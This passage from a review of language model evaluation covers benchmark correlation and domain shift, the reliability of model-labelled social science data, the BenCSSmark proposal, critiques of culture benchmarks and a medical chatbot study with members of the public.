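Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, but they did not form a separate factor. Describing each model with three factors still gave slightly better predictions of its score on a missing benchmark than describing it with one. For the work benchmarks, the improvement was about 4% of the variation in scores, and it disappeared with some prediction methods. A single number therefore captures most of what the 12 benchmarks measure, though probably not everything.

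This is good evidence that in-house benchmarks can predict one another's rankings. It is weaker evidence about outside tasks, because all 12 benchmarks had already attracted enough interest to appear on a leaderboard. Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every model scored 20 points lower on a new benchmark, that benchmark's correlation with the others would not change.

### What counts as out of domain?

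Wikipedia text was familiar to the models on the SQuAD leaderboard, while Amazon reviews were mostly new to them. A current language model has probably been trained on both. Yuan and colleagues could not tell which of the BOSS datasets were new to large language models. They considered a shift in time the only confirmed kind, since text written after the training data ended must be new.

Work on image models shows that guesses about what a model saw in training can be misleading. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and captions on the web, became known for recognising objects in sketches as well as photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes much of this success to sketches and similar pictures in the training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues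 (2023) compared models trained on two different image collections. Models trained on the second collection seemed more robust when the first served as the "inside" test, and the result reversed when the second did. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for both inside scores.

"Out of domain" can mean that a text is new to the model, that it did not guide the model's development, or only that it differs from a named benchmark. Outsiders can rarely establish either of the first two for a commercial model, except with recent or private material. They can always check whether a text differs from a named benchmark, and for many purposes that is enough. For example, a shop that uses a model to analyze reviews doesn't mind if the model does well because it was trained on millions of them, provided that it was not trained on the test answers.

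The shop can use public benchmarks to narrow down the candidates, then label some of its own reviews and test the remaining models on them. With 200 randomly chosen reviews and a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error is about six points either way. That is enough to detect a drop as large as the one on Amazon reviews, but not to choose between two models a point apart.

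## Social scientists' coding tasks

Social scientists have long labeled samples of their own texts by hand, as the shop would do with its reviews. A political scientist who suspects that protests make governments lose votes might collect 50,000 news articles and need to know which ones report a protest. Readers, often students, follow a codebook to label some of the articles. Social scientists call this coding, though it involves no programming. They then count the labels, compare groups, or look for links with other data such as election results.

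A language model can label all 50,000 articles quickly and cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT as a measurement tool* describes software that uses the company's models for tasks such as rating speeches on populism or sorting court cases by subject. These are outside tasks in a fairly strict sense, because the people who choose the categories want to learn about politics or society rather than about models.

### One word, several definitions

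Categories in a codebook often have familiar names but cover different cases than a reader would expect. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks. ACE comes from a programme for extracting information from text, ACLED covers political violence and protest, CAMEO is a scheme for computer-coded news events, and the Crowd Counting Consortium records protests in the United States.

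| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Apparently yes | Yes |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes | No | Yes, as a "riot" | Yes |
| A labour strike | Yes | No | Yes, as a subtype | Not recorded |
| A gathering in favour of a policy | Not mentioned | No | No, a form of cooperation | No, a "rally" |
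| An online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

Which of these definitions is right depends on the research question. A researcher who thinks that large peaceful crowds make people feel safer opposing a government should exclude riots, but one studying damage to shops should include them.

If the prompt is only "Classify as protest: yes/no", the model has to use whatever meaning of "protest" it learned in training. A student given the same instruction would soon ask whether strikes count, but the model returns a plausible label, so the researcher may never notice that the definition is missing.

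### Codebook or label name?

Supplying the full codebook helps only if the model follows it. Halterman and Keith (2024) tested this in *Codebook LLMs* by putting the whole codebook in the prompt and comparing the model's labels with human ones on three datasets. BFRS contains short summaries of violent events in Pakistan, CCC contains news articles about American protests, and the third contains sentences from party manifestos.

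The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 1, calculated from the documents in each category rather than the words in each answer. The researchers averaged them across categories, giving more weight to the more common ones.

| | BFRS | CCC | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| Words in the codebook | 1,614 | 608 | 3,910 |
| Always choosing the commonest category | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
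| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B after training on hand-labelled examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

In the published version of the study, Halterman and Keith (2025) say they had hoped for scores above 0.7. Without extra training, neither model scored that high on any dataset.

Seven checks, all run on BFRS, help explain the low scores. In the first three, which were easy, the model had to answer with a label from the codebook, match a definition copied from the codebook to its label, and correctly label examples copied from the codebook. Three of the four models tested did well on these, and the researchers dropped the fourth, OLMo 7B. For the next check, they reordered the categories, which should not affect the answers, but every model changed some of its labels.

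The last three checks tested more directly whether Llama and Mistral followed the written rules. In one, the researchers added a note to the codebook saying that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. Both models did poorly. In the other two checks, the researchers replaced informative names such as "riot" with generic ones such as "LABEL_1", or paired each name with another category's definition. Scores fell both times, so the models were relying partly on the names. People might also make mistakes if "riot" were defined as a drone strike, but Halterman and Keith did not test people on the swapped codebook.

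Mistral's individual mistakes fit the same explanation. It labelled a manifesto sentence about education spending as support for welfare, though the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled an article as a "rally" when the first sentence contained that word but the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. However, when Halterman and Keith reviewed 50 of Mistral's answers on CCC, they judged the human label to be wrong in 10% of cases.

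Extra training raised every score. For BFRS it took almost 21,000 hand-labelled examples, though the improvement levelled off after about a tenth of them. Better formatting took less work, and rewriting the CCC codebook with separate headings for definitions, clarifications and exceptions raised Llama's score from 0.48 to 0.61. All four models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

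### Everyday labels and expert labels

An older and broader test suggests that models' performance depends more on what the label means than on the academic field. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models, up to the original GPT-4, on 25 tasks in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* The best scores, out of 100, were 77.4 for detecting misinformation, 76.0 for identifying the writer's stance on an issue and 70.8 for recognising emotions. The best score for rating empathy in conversations about mental health was 35.9, compared with 33.3 for random guessing. A smaller model trained specifically for that task scored 71.6.

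Ziems and colleagues suggest that models did well when a label had its everyday meaning, such as "anger", and badly when it came from an expert's classification scheme. In a task on implicit hate speech, for instance, GPT-3.5 often chose the familiar label "stereotype" over a more specialised one such as "white grievance".

But as Halterman and Keith point out, most of the prompts in these experiments left out the definitions. A low score on an expert category therefore shows that the model could not guess a technical meaning from its name, but doesn't show whether it could apply a definition. The original GPT-4 scored 6.4 on empathy. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 16.7, so many of GPT-4's answers were probably refusals or in a form that the scoring program could not read.

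Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list four possible reasons for a failure like this. The task may be beyond any language model, or only beyond the one tested. Training meant to make the model safe and helpful may interfere, or the prompt may be poor. One model's failure with one prompt cannot show which reason applies, or that the human label was right. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 texts on which every model disagreed with the human label for emotion, and judged that label wrong in at least 18.

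### How an accurate model can reverse a finding

Social scientists usually care more about comparing groups than about any single label. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hostile language is more common in posts by group A or group B, and the model is over 80% accurate for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are really hostile | 30% | 20% |
| Hostile posts that the model finds | 70% | 90% |
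| Harmless posts that it wrongly flags | 10% | 20% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all posts | 21% | 18% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all posts | 7% | 16% |
| **Share the model reports as hostile** | **28%** | **34%** |
| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |

The model's labels could show group B as more hostile when group A really is, if group B's members often swear at one another in a friendly way while group A's prefer sarcasm. With 1,000 posts from each group, the false difference would be statistically significant, and more posts would make it look even more certain.

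If π is the true share of hostile posts, s the share of them that the model finds, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

**reported share = s × π + f × (1 − π)**

When s and f are the same in both groups, the reported difference is (s − f) times the true one. The difference shrinks but keeps its direction, provided the model flags hostile posts more often than harmless ones. For example, if group B had group A's error rates, the model would report 28% and 22%. The direction can reverse only if the error rates differ between the groups, which researchers cannot detect from a single overall accuracy figure. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that imperfect labels can distort later statistics however accurate they appear.

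### Testing thousands of conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. The name comes from "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In the paper, "LLM hacking" means any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

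Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including classifying manifesto sentences as left or right and identifying misinformation about COVID-19. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they divided a set of texts into two groups and checked whether a label was more common in one group than in the other. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones? About half of the divisions were based on information from the original studies, such as the writer's sex, and the rest on whether a text contained a certain keyword.

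For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test (a logistic regression) on the human labels and on the model's labels, and treated the human result as correct. The model's labels could lead to three kinds of wrong conclusion:

- a false positive, where only the model's labels show a significant difference (p below 0.05)
- a missed difference, where only the human labels show one
- a reversal, where both show one but in opposite directions

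The overall risk combines them:

**risk = (false-positive rate + missed rate + reversal rate) / 2**

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The other two rates cover those for which they did.

| Model | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
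| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Labels chosen at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even GPT-4o's labels led to a wrong conclusion almost a third of the time. When the labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average. Labelling accuracy only partly predicted the risk of a wrong conclusion. In one task, based on 489 essays, some labels had an F1 of 93% but a risk of 50%.

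The formula gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, whatever the mix in actual research. It also counts a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, though the two results are almost the same. The result therefore does not imply that a third of published findings based on model labels are wrong. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. But they remained common well away from it, so closeness to the threshold explains only some of them.

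The study also offers some evidence in favour of in-house benchmarks. Models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, had an average risk of about 30%, compared with close to 50% for models that scored below 20%. A general benchmark therefore helped to identify the better models for social science, though its scores did not show how often even those models would give misleading results.

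### Would a better prompt or a newer model help?

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical analysis could explain. This is weak evidence against careful prompting, because the analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. It also held labelling accuracy constant, and a better prompt would mainly improve accuracy.

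A more serious objection is that newer models may do better. The study's models belong to the GPT-4o generation, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left almost no room to reason through a difficult case. Current models with time to reason would probably make fewer errors, but the study cannot show how many fewer. Among the older models, the gains from size were already shrinking. Llama's risk fell by almost 14 points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion.

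Using more capable models also does not stop a researcher from picking a model and prompt that give the desired answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These figures partly reflect the number of combinations tried, which was at least 90 per task. With the usual 5% error rate, 90 independent tests would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. When only the seven best models were used, at least one combination still gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real difference.

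Researchers can prevent this by publishing their choice of model, prompt and analysis in advance, a practice called preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to the next model a developer releases, which nobody can have tried beforehand. In its preregistered experiment, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a manipulated result on an earlier model failed to do so on the next one.

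### When people disagree

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so they could treat the remaining labels as correct. Research projects cannot avoid disputed texts so easily. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) kept them in. The researchers chose one yes-or-no category from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per category. The three, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled every text separately, as did 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

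In the seven studies where people agreed with one another more, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, agreement between people was only 0.28, while the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44.

Recent models therefore agreed with these coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and both kinds of disagreement tended to occur on the same texts. The three students agreed on whether a speech used emotive rhetoric 53% of the time, no better than chance, so a model that disagrees with one of them on such a text is not clearly wrong.

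The result does not show that models match a trained team of experts. Coders normally do a practice round and discuss difficult cases. The students did neither, so their agreement was probably lower than a trained team's. The codebooks were also drafted from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, though the main findings held for three studies with more detailed original codebooks. In two other checks, the students disagreed with the original coders or subject experts no more than they disagreed with one another.

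In at least one study, unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a codebook for finding references to an adversary's domestic politics, adding firmer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The students may have improved partly because they were seeing the same 100 texts a second time, but that would not explain why the models improved.

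A good codebook matters even if the model never makes a mistake. If a codebook does not say whether riots count, an expert can follow it perfectly and still include the wrong events. Halterman and Keith showed in simulations that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction based on the expert's labels removes this error.

Unclear codebooks don't explain every failure, though. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested seven models on descriptions of people acting in synchrony. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a text described people singing together (0.92), but the models' average F1 was 0.57. That average includes at least one model, a version of Llama 3.2, that answered "yes" to almost everything, so the best model may have done much better.

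Agreement between people can also be misleading. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and model readings without knowing which was which. The expert sometimes preferred the model's reading to one the human coders had agreed on. For other categories, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert rejected both readings. Using human consensus as the standard would have counted the model's better readings as errors and missed the mistakes it shared with people.

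Experts and models sometimes measure different things. Benoit, De Marchi and Laver (2026), in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, argue that carefully used models can be legitimate scientific instruments for scoring party manifestos. Their models' scores differed from expert judgements on issues such as decentralisation, where parties avoid putting unpopular positions in writing. The researchers regard this difference as a finding about parties rather than a fault in the method. That is plausible, because experts know things about a party that its manifesto leaves out, but the models could produce the same gap by misreading the text.

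Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on labels, while Baumann and colleagues measured agreement on conclusions, so their results can both be right. In the example of the hostile posts, a human coder could be exactly as accurate as the model in each group but make the same kinds of errors in both. The human labels would then give the right direction, and the model's labels would give the wrong one.

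### What a hand-labelled sample can correct

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, argue that researchers should check their own measurements even when a model has a good benchmark score. They recommend starting with small, open models so that other researchers can repeat the work exactly. Baumann and colleagues found that the smallest models were the most misleading, but that Llama 3.1 70B, which is open, did about as well as GPT-4o. The labels researchers produce when checking their measurements can be useful in other projects, and the BenCSSmark benchmark would pool them.

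The usual correction starts with a random sample that people have labelled:

**corrected share = model's share in all texts − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample**

Each label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the hostile posts, a large sample would show that the model's figure is 2 percentage points too low in group A and 14 too high in group B. Subtracting these errors corrects the figures from 28% and 34% to 30% and 20%. The researcher must correct each group separately, because a single correction based on a sample drawn equally from both would subtract 6 points from each, leaving 22% and 28%, which would still wrongly put group B higher.

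Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using hand labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left the false-positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference, a more elaborate version of the correction above, lowered it to about 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. But corrections of this kind raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. Using hand labels to choose the best model for each task, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the overall risk by about 4 points.

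Using only hand labels, without the model, often worked best. With 100 hand labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, and with 1,000 the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used model labels. Small samples produce few false positives partly because they rarely produce any statistically significant result. If the researcher hand-labelled 50 posts from each group as hostile or harmless, the true difference of 10 points would be statistically significant only about 20% of the time. With 500 from each group, it would be significant about 96% of the time.

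A rough calculation shows why the model adds so little. With 200 hand-labelled posts from group A, the margin of error is 6.4 points either way. Adding the model's labels for a very large number of other posts, with the correction, reduces it only to 5.5 points. In group B, the margin is about 5.5 points with or without the model, because the model's errors vary as much from post to post as the true labels do. If the model were 95% accurate in group A, and its errors in the two directions balanced, the margin would fall to 3.1 points. Reaching that by hand would take more than 800 labelled posts.

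## BenCSSmark, a benchmark built from social science projects

Social scientists put a lot of work into labelling texts by hand, yet most use their labels for a single project. In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) propose collecting these labels into a benchmark for language models. They presented the idea, along with 27 datasets in French, at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026. The team, which includes sociologists, linguists and computer scientists, is part of Pantagruel, a project funded by France's National Research Agency that also builds French language models.

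Their argument has four steps:

1. Social scientists produce dozens of carefully labelled datasets a year, often with an expert doing the labelling.
2. The datasets are scattered and uncatalogued, so model builders rarely use them as tests.
3. Developers therefore do not tune models for these tasks, and nobody knows how well models do on most of them.
4. The datasets would thus be a fresh test of whether a model's abilities carry over to unfamiliar work.

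Chatelain and colleagues also explain why such a benchmark did not already exist. Social scientists have not traditionally used shared tests to measure progress, so each study reports its own accuracy figures in its own format. Language-processing researchers interested in social questions have focused on sentiment, hate speech, misinformation and stance, which resemble their usual tasks and have commercial uses. Many other social science tasks are hard to standardise because scholars disagree about what "populism" or "social class" means and often invent categories for a particular question. The HELM team had also found no standard task for computational social science.

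### From unnamed sources to reform pledges

Four of the datasets show the range.

| What the labeller decides | Texts | Number | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence quote an unnamed source? | National newspapers, 1945–2018 | 10,633 sentences | 2 experts, 3 assistants |
| Is the tweet critical? | Tweets about politics, 2022–2023 | 651 tweets | 1 expert |
| Does the sentence pledge a reform? | French party programmes, 2015–2024 | 28,215 sentences | 1 expert |
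| Does the speaker appeal to what most people think? | Radio opinion pieces, 2017–2023 | 900 paragraphs | 4 assistants |

The interest in unnamed sources comes from a dispute about when French political reporters turned from covering policy to covering backstage manoeuvres. Scholars date the change to the 1960s, the 1980s or the 2000s. Ollion and Do, in *Learning to Analyze, Learning to Produce Data*, describe an early attempt to settle this using 65,100 articles by political journalists at *Le Monde*. A keyword search would miss many of the quotes from unnamed sources, because reporters introduce them in countless ways, such as "among those close to Martine Aubry, people think that...".

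As with the hostile posts, uneven errors could produce a false finding. Suppose 5% of sentences quoted an unnamed source in both 1955 and 2015, but the model found half of the older quotes and 80% of the recent ones. Even with no false alarms, its results would show a rise from 2.5% to 4%. A test that covers seven decades of news could reveal this problem, which recent news alone would not show.

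The tweets come from Annina Claesson's study of messages to French members of parliament. Claesson wanted to know how many messages were critical without being hateful, and how many were supportive. An ordinary toxicity detector would group "You voted for a shameful law and we will remember it" either with the insults or with all the other messages. No existing tool made the distinctions Claesson needed, so she built one.

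The name of the pledge category is also not enough to tell which promises belong in it. The main table in the *BenCSSmark* paper calls it "reform pledge", but the appendix calls it "institutional reform pledge". A promise to change the pension system fits the first name but perhaps not the second.

### Keeping the disagreements

Most benchmarks store one correct label for each item. For the BenCSSmark texts they labelled themselves, Chatelain and colleagues kept each person's label as well as the agreed one. Low agreement between labellers can be a sign that a text is ambiguous. The team also wants to preserve differences between readers that a majority vote would erase, an approach called perspectivism. Where they can, they record information about the labellers' backgrounds.

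Individual labels also show how high a score could possibly be. If a model must give one answer per text, the most often it can agree with a randomly chosen labeller is

**ceiling = average, over all texts, of the share of labellers who chose the commonest label**

Suppose four assistants label a set of radio paragraphs. They all agree on 60% of the paragraphs, split three to one on 25% and split evenly on 15%. The ceiling is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 86%. A model that scored 84% could improve very little, though a reader who saw only that score might think the model mediocre.

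Evaluators could also ask the model for a probability and compare it with the share of people who said yes. If people were evenly split on a paragraph, "50%" would then be a better answer than "99%". Chatelain and colleagues call for scoring methods that allow for ambiguity but do not propose one.

Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, recommends keeping disagreements that reflect different interpretations rather than mistakes. Different interpretations are hard to tell from mistakes afterwards, and Nakamura and colleagues found that a vague codebook can cause much of the disagreement.

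BenCSSmark offers individual annotators' labels for only 5 of its 27 datasets. One expert labelled everything in 13 others, and one assistant labelled everything in another. Because those 14 datasets have labels from only one person, nobody can calculate a ceiling for them or tell whether a model that disagrees with a label is wrong.

Some evidence supports relying on one expert. Do, Ollion and Shen (2024), in *The Augmented Social Scientist*, found that an expert could quickly train an accurate classifier, and that under some conditions the classifier labelled texts better than people did. CNRS's summary of the paper adds that for harder tasks, one expert's labels are better than a larger number from other people. But this does not show that two experts would agree. Karjus notes that labels from a single expert are common in many disciplines, and considers them less well established but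 not invalid. Asking a second expert to relabel up to 200 texts in each of the 14 datasets would take fewer than 2,800 labels and resolve most of the doubt.

### How unfamiliar are the tasks?

Social scientists plausibly have plenty of datasets, although Chatelain and colleagues do not count them. Twelve contacts account for all 27 datasets in the collection, and three of those contacts account for 13. Several of the contacts are Ollion's co-authors, and five of the datasets come from a thesis that Ollion co-supervised.

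A task's chance of entering BenCSSmark therefore depended heavily on whom the team knew. That need not bias the scores, because the BenCSSmark team, unlike SuperGLUE's makers, does not report looking at a model's results when choosing tasks. The selection could still be biased towards easy tasks, because many of these researchers label texts to train a classifier and may abandon a category that the classifier cannot learn.

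*TextClass Benchmark* (2024) ranks models on classifying texts for the social sciences, so the claim that nobody has compiled such tests is too strong. Its project page, *TextClass-Benchmark*, reports 112 models tested and lists toxicity and misinformation among its topics, which fits the complaint that research favours a few commercially useful tasks. *Measuring scalar constructs in social science with LLMs*, by Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, also uses several political science datasets to study qualities that vary by degree, such as how emotional a speech is.

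Developers have tuned models for some of these tasks too. *Leveraging Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Policy Topic Classification* (2024) describes models trained to sort texts by policy topic, and one BenCSSmark dataset contains tweets sorted into 24 policy issues. Another dataset, on news that treats politics as a horse race, comes from the study by Do and colleagues, who had already trained classifiers to recognise such coverage.

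An unusual category can still be easy to classify. In the *Le Monde* project, Ollion and Do trained an older French model, CamemBERT, to decide whether a headline was only about politicians' dealings with one another, and it reached an F1 of 0.97. But these results come from specially trained models. For most of the 27 datasets, it is still unknown how well a current general model would do with only the codebook.

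### A stress test without results

Chatelain and colleagues call BenCSSmark a stress test that can expose weaknesses "invisible in conventional benchmarks", but they publish no model scores, so this is a hypothesis. Other researchers have measured many errors in social science labelling, which makes low scores on some tasks likely. Showing that BenCSSmark exposes hidden weaknesses would also require showing that conventional benchmarks miss them. Baumann and colleagues found that models with better scores on a general knowledge test also led to fewer wrong conclusions in social science.

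The project did not use BenCSSmark in the published tests of its own models. In *Pantagruel*, Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) tested them on standard French material, including Amazon reviews, hotel reservations, medical texts and questions about Wikipedia passages. Eight of BenCSSmark's ten authors also worked on that paper. It came out in January, four months before the BenCSSmark presentation, so the new datasets may not have been ready.

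More varied tasks might have helped. The best Pantagruel model and the older CamemBERT effectively tied on the Amazon reviews, scoring 94.0 and 93.7 respectively.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by running a few dozen models on BenCSSmark and on a standard French suite. If each model's standard score accurately predicted its BenCSSmark score, social scientists could use the new benchmark to estimate how many errors to expect, but it would help them little in choosing a model. If models with equal standard scores performed very differently on BenCSSmark, by more than chance could explain, that would support the claim about hidden weaknesses.

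BenCSSmark also allows a cleaner test of whether a model's performance carries over from one type of text to another. Chatelain asks, in Polytechnique Insights' *Is generative AI a winning tool for research?*, whether good performance on tweets guarantees similar performance on news articles or speeches. Two of the datasets cover the same concept, appeals to majority opinion, one in 900 paragraphs of radio opinion pieces and the other in 900 paragraphs of politicians' speeches. If a model got about 80% right on the radio pieces, a drop of more than about four points on the speeches would be hard to explain by chance. Some other datasets are too small for this kind of comparison. On the 130 Wikipedia passages that labellers checked for bias, the margin of error at the same accuracy would be about seven points either way.

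Good results on BenCSSmark would not show everything that Chatelain and colleagues hope to measure. They write that performance on social science tasks indicates how well a model deals with "moral ambiguity", but doing well at sorting newspaper articles into 13 news categories is weak evidence of that.

### Closed data and narrower disciplines

The team planned to make BenCSSmark public but has kept it closed for now. Publishers own the newspaper archives, and other texts may identify people. Outsiders therefore cannot check the labels or repeat a test.

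Keeping the labels private makes contamination less likely, but it doesn't protect labels that earlier studies may have released, and the articles and tweets may already be in the training data. Testing commercial models is also awkward because the tester would normally have to send the texts to the developer's servers. In the interview with Polytechnique Insights, Chatelain warns scientists against sharing sensitive data with private companies. SQuAD's organisers avoided this problem by running competitors' programs themselves, but few companies would hand over a leading model today.

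The proposal also has two conflicting aims. Chatelain and colleagues want developers to train models on social scientists' data to make the models more useful, but they also want the data to be a fresh test, and the same labels cannot do both. Holding back whole datasets for testing would be better than splitting each one at random, because a random split would leave the training and test parts too alike.

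Chatelain and colleagues also worry about how a successful benchmark would affect their own disciplines. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. If developers built models around a fixed set of categories, social scientists might gradually adopt those categories because the tools for them worked well. Someone with Claesson's question might then settle for the labels "toxic" and "not toxic".

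As a safeguard, the team labels each dataset by features such as period and type of text, so that users can look at the relevant results instead of a single average. It also plans to keep adding datasets. Neither measure would stop somebody else from publishing an average, as GLUE's makers did. The risk is low while BenCSSmark is closed and has no ranking of models, but it would grow if developers started paying attention to it, which is the proposal's goal.

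### Criticising the concept instead of supplying data

Social scientists can also improve tests by examining what the tests are meant to measure. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 hand-picked benchmarks related to culture. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and EPFL, both known for computer science, so they are only partly outsiders.

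They found that benchmark makers treat culture as a set of facts, as shared preferences, as behaviour in a particular situation or as a source of stereotypes. Most prominent tests rely on facts and preferences, such as which food belongs to which holiday. Anthropologists usually study culture as something that people practise, argue about and change.

The review identifies six common faults. Its table has 21 benchmarks, one more than the text mentions.

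| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| Material from online platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban | 20 |
| A few labellers represent a whole culture | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes-or-no answers simplify moral questions | 7 |
| Countries stand in for cultures | 6 |
| The majority view counts as the correct answer | 6 |
| Questions lack historical or social context | 4 |

These counts are rough. For example, the text criticises BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for lacking social history, but the table does not mark it for that fault. The examples were also hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the faults are among all culture benchmarks.

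AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead every stage, from defining the problem to judging the results. Like the BenCSSmark team, they tested no models, so they do not show that better-designed tests would change the scores or rankings. But their review can reveal problems that more data would not fix. For example, they say SeaExam treats Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as one culture, and adding thousands of questions to a test that does this would not make it a good test of any of the three cultures.

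Their objection to relying on a few labellers applies less to BenCSSmark, even though many of its experts labelled alone. An expert who labels reform pledges applies a written definition, and another expert can check the result, whereas someone who decides what counts as polite in Thailand speaks for about 70 million people.

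## Medical chatbots tested with members of the public

Most of the tests described so far score what a model writes. That isn't enough for a medical chatbot, because a correct answer helps only if the reader understands it and acts on it. Surveys suggest that about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what is wrong and where to go for care. Practising doctors wrote the cases and the answers. Andrew Bean, of the University of Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. A few co-authors worked for AI companies or for MLCommons, an industry body that builds benchmarks, but none worked for the makers of the models tested.

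### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten cases, each about a person at home with a health problem. The problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Each case also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. The doctors revised the cases until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists.

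The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK. They imagined they were the patient and said which service they needed and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. The answer about conditions was correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which it was. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Most participants did two cases, and each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the cases and asked it the same questions.

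| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

The last row is approximate. Bean and colleagues report that the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group. If people with a chatbot succeeded a third of the time, their odds were 1 to 2, or 0.5. Multiplying by 1.76 gives the control group odds of 0.88, or a success rate of 47%. Of all 2,400 answers about the level of care, 43.0% were right, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group.

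People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a condition and about as good at choosing where to go for care. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

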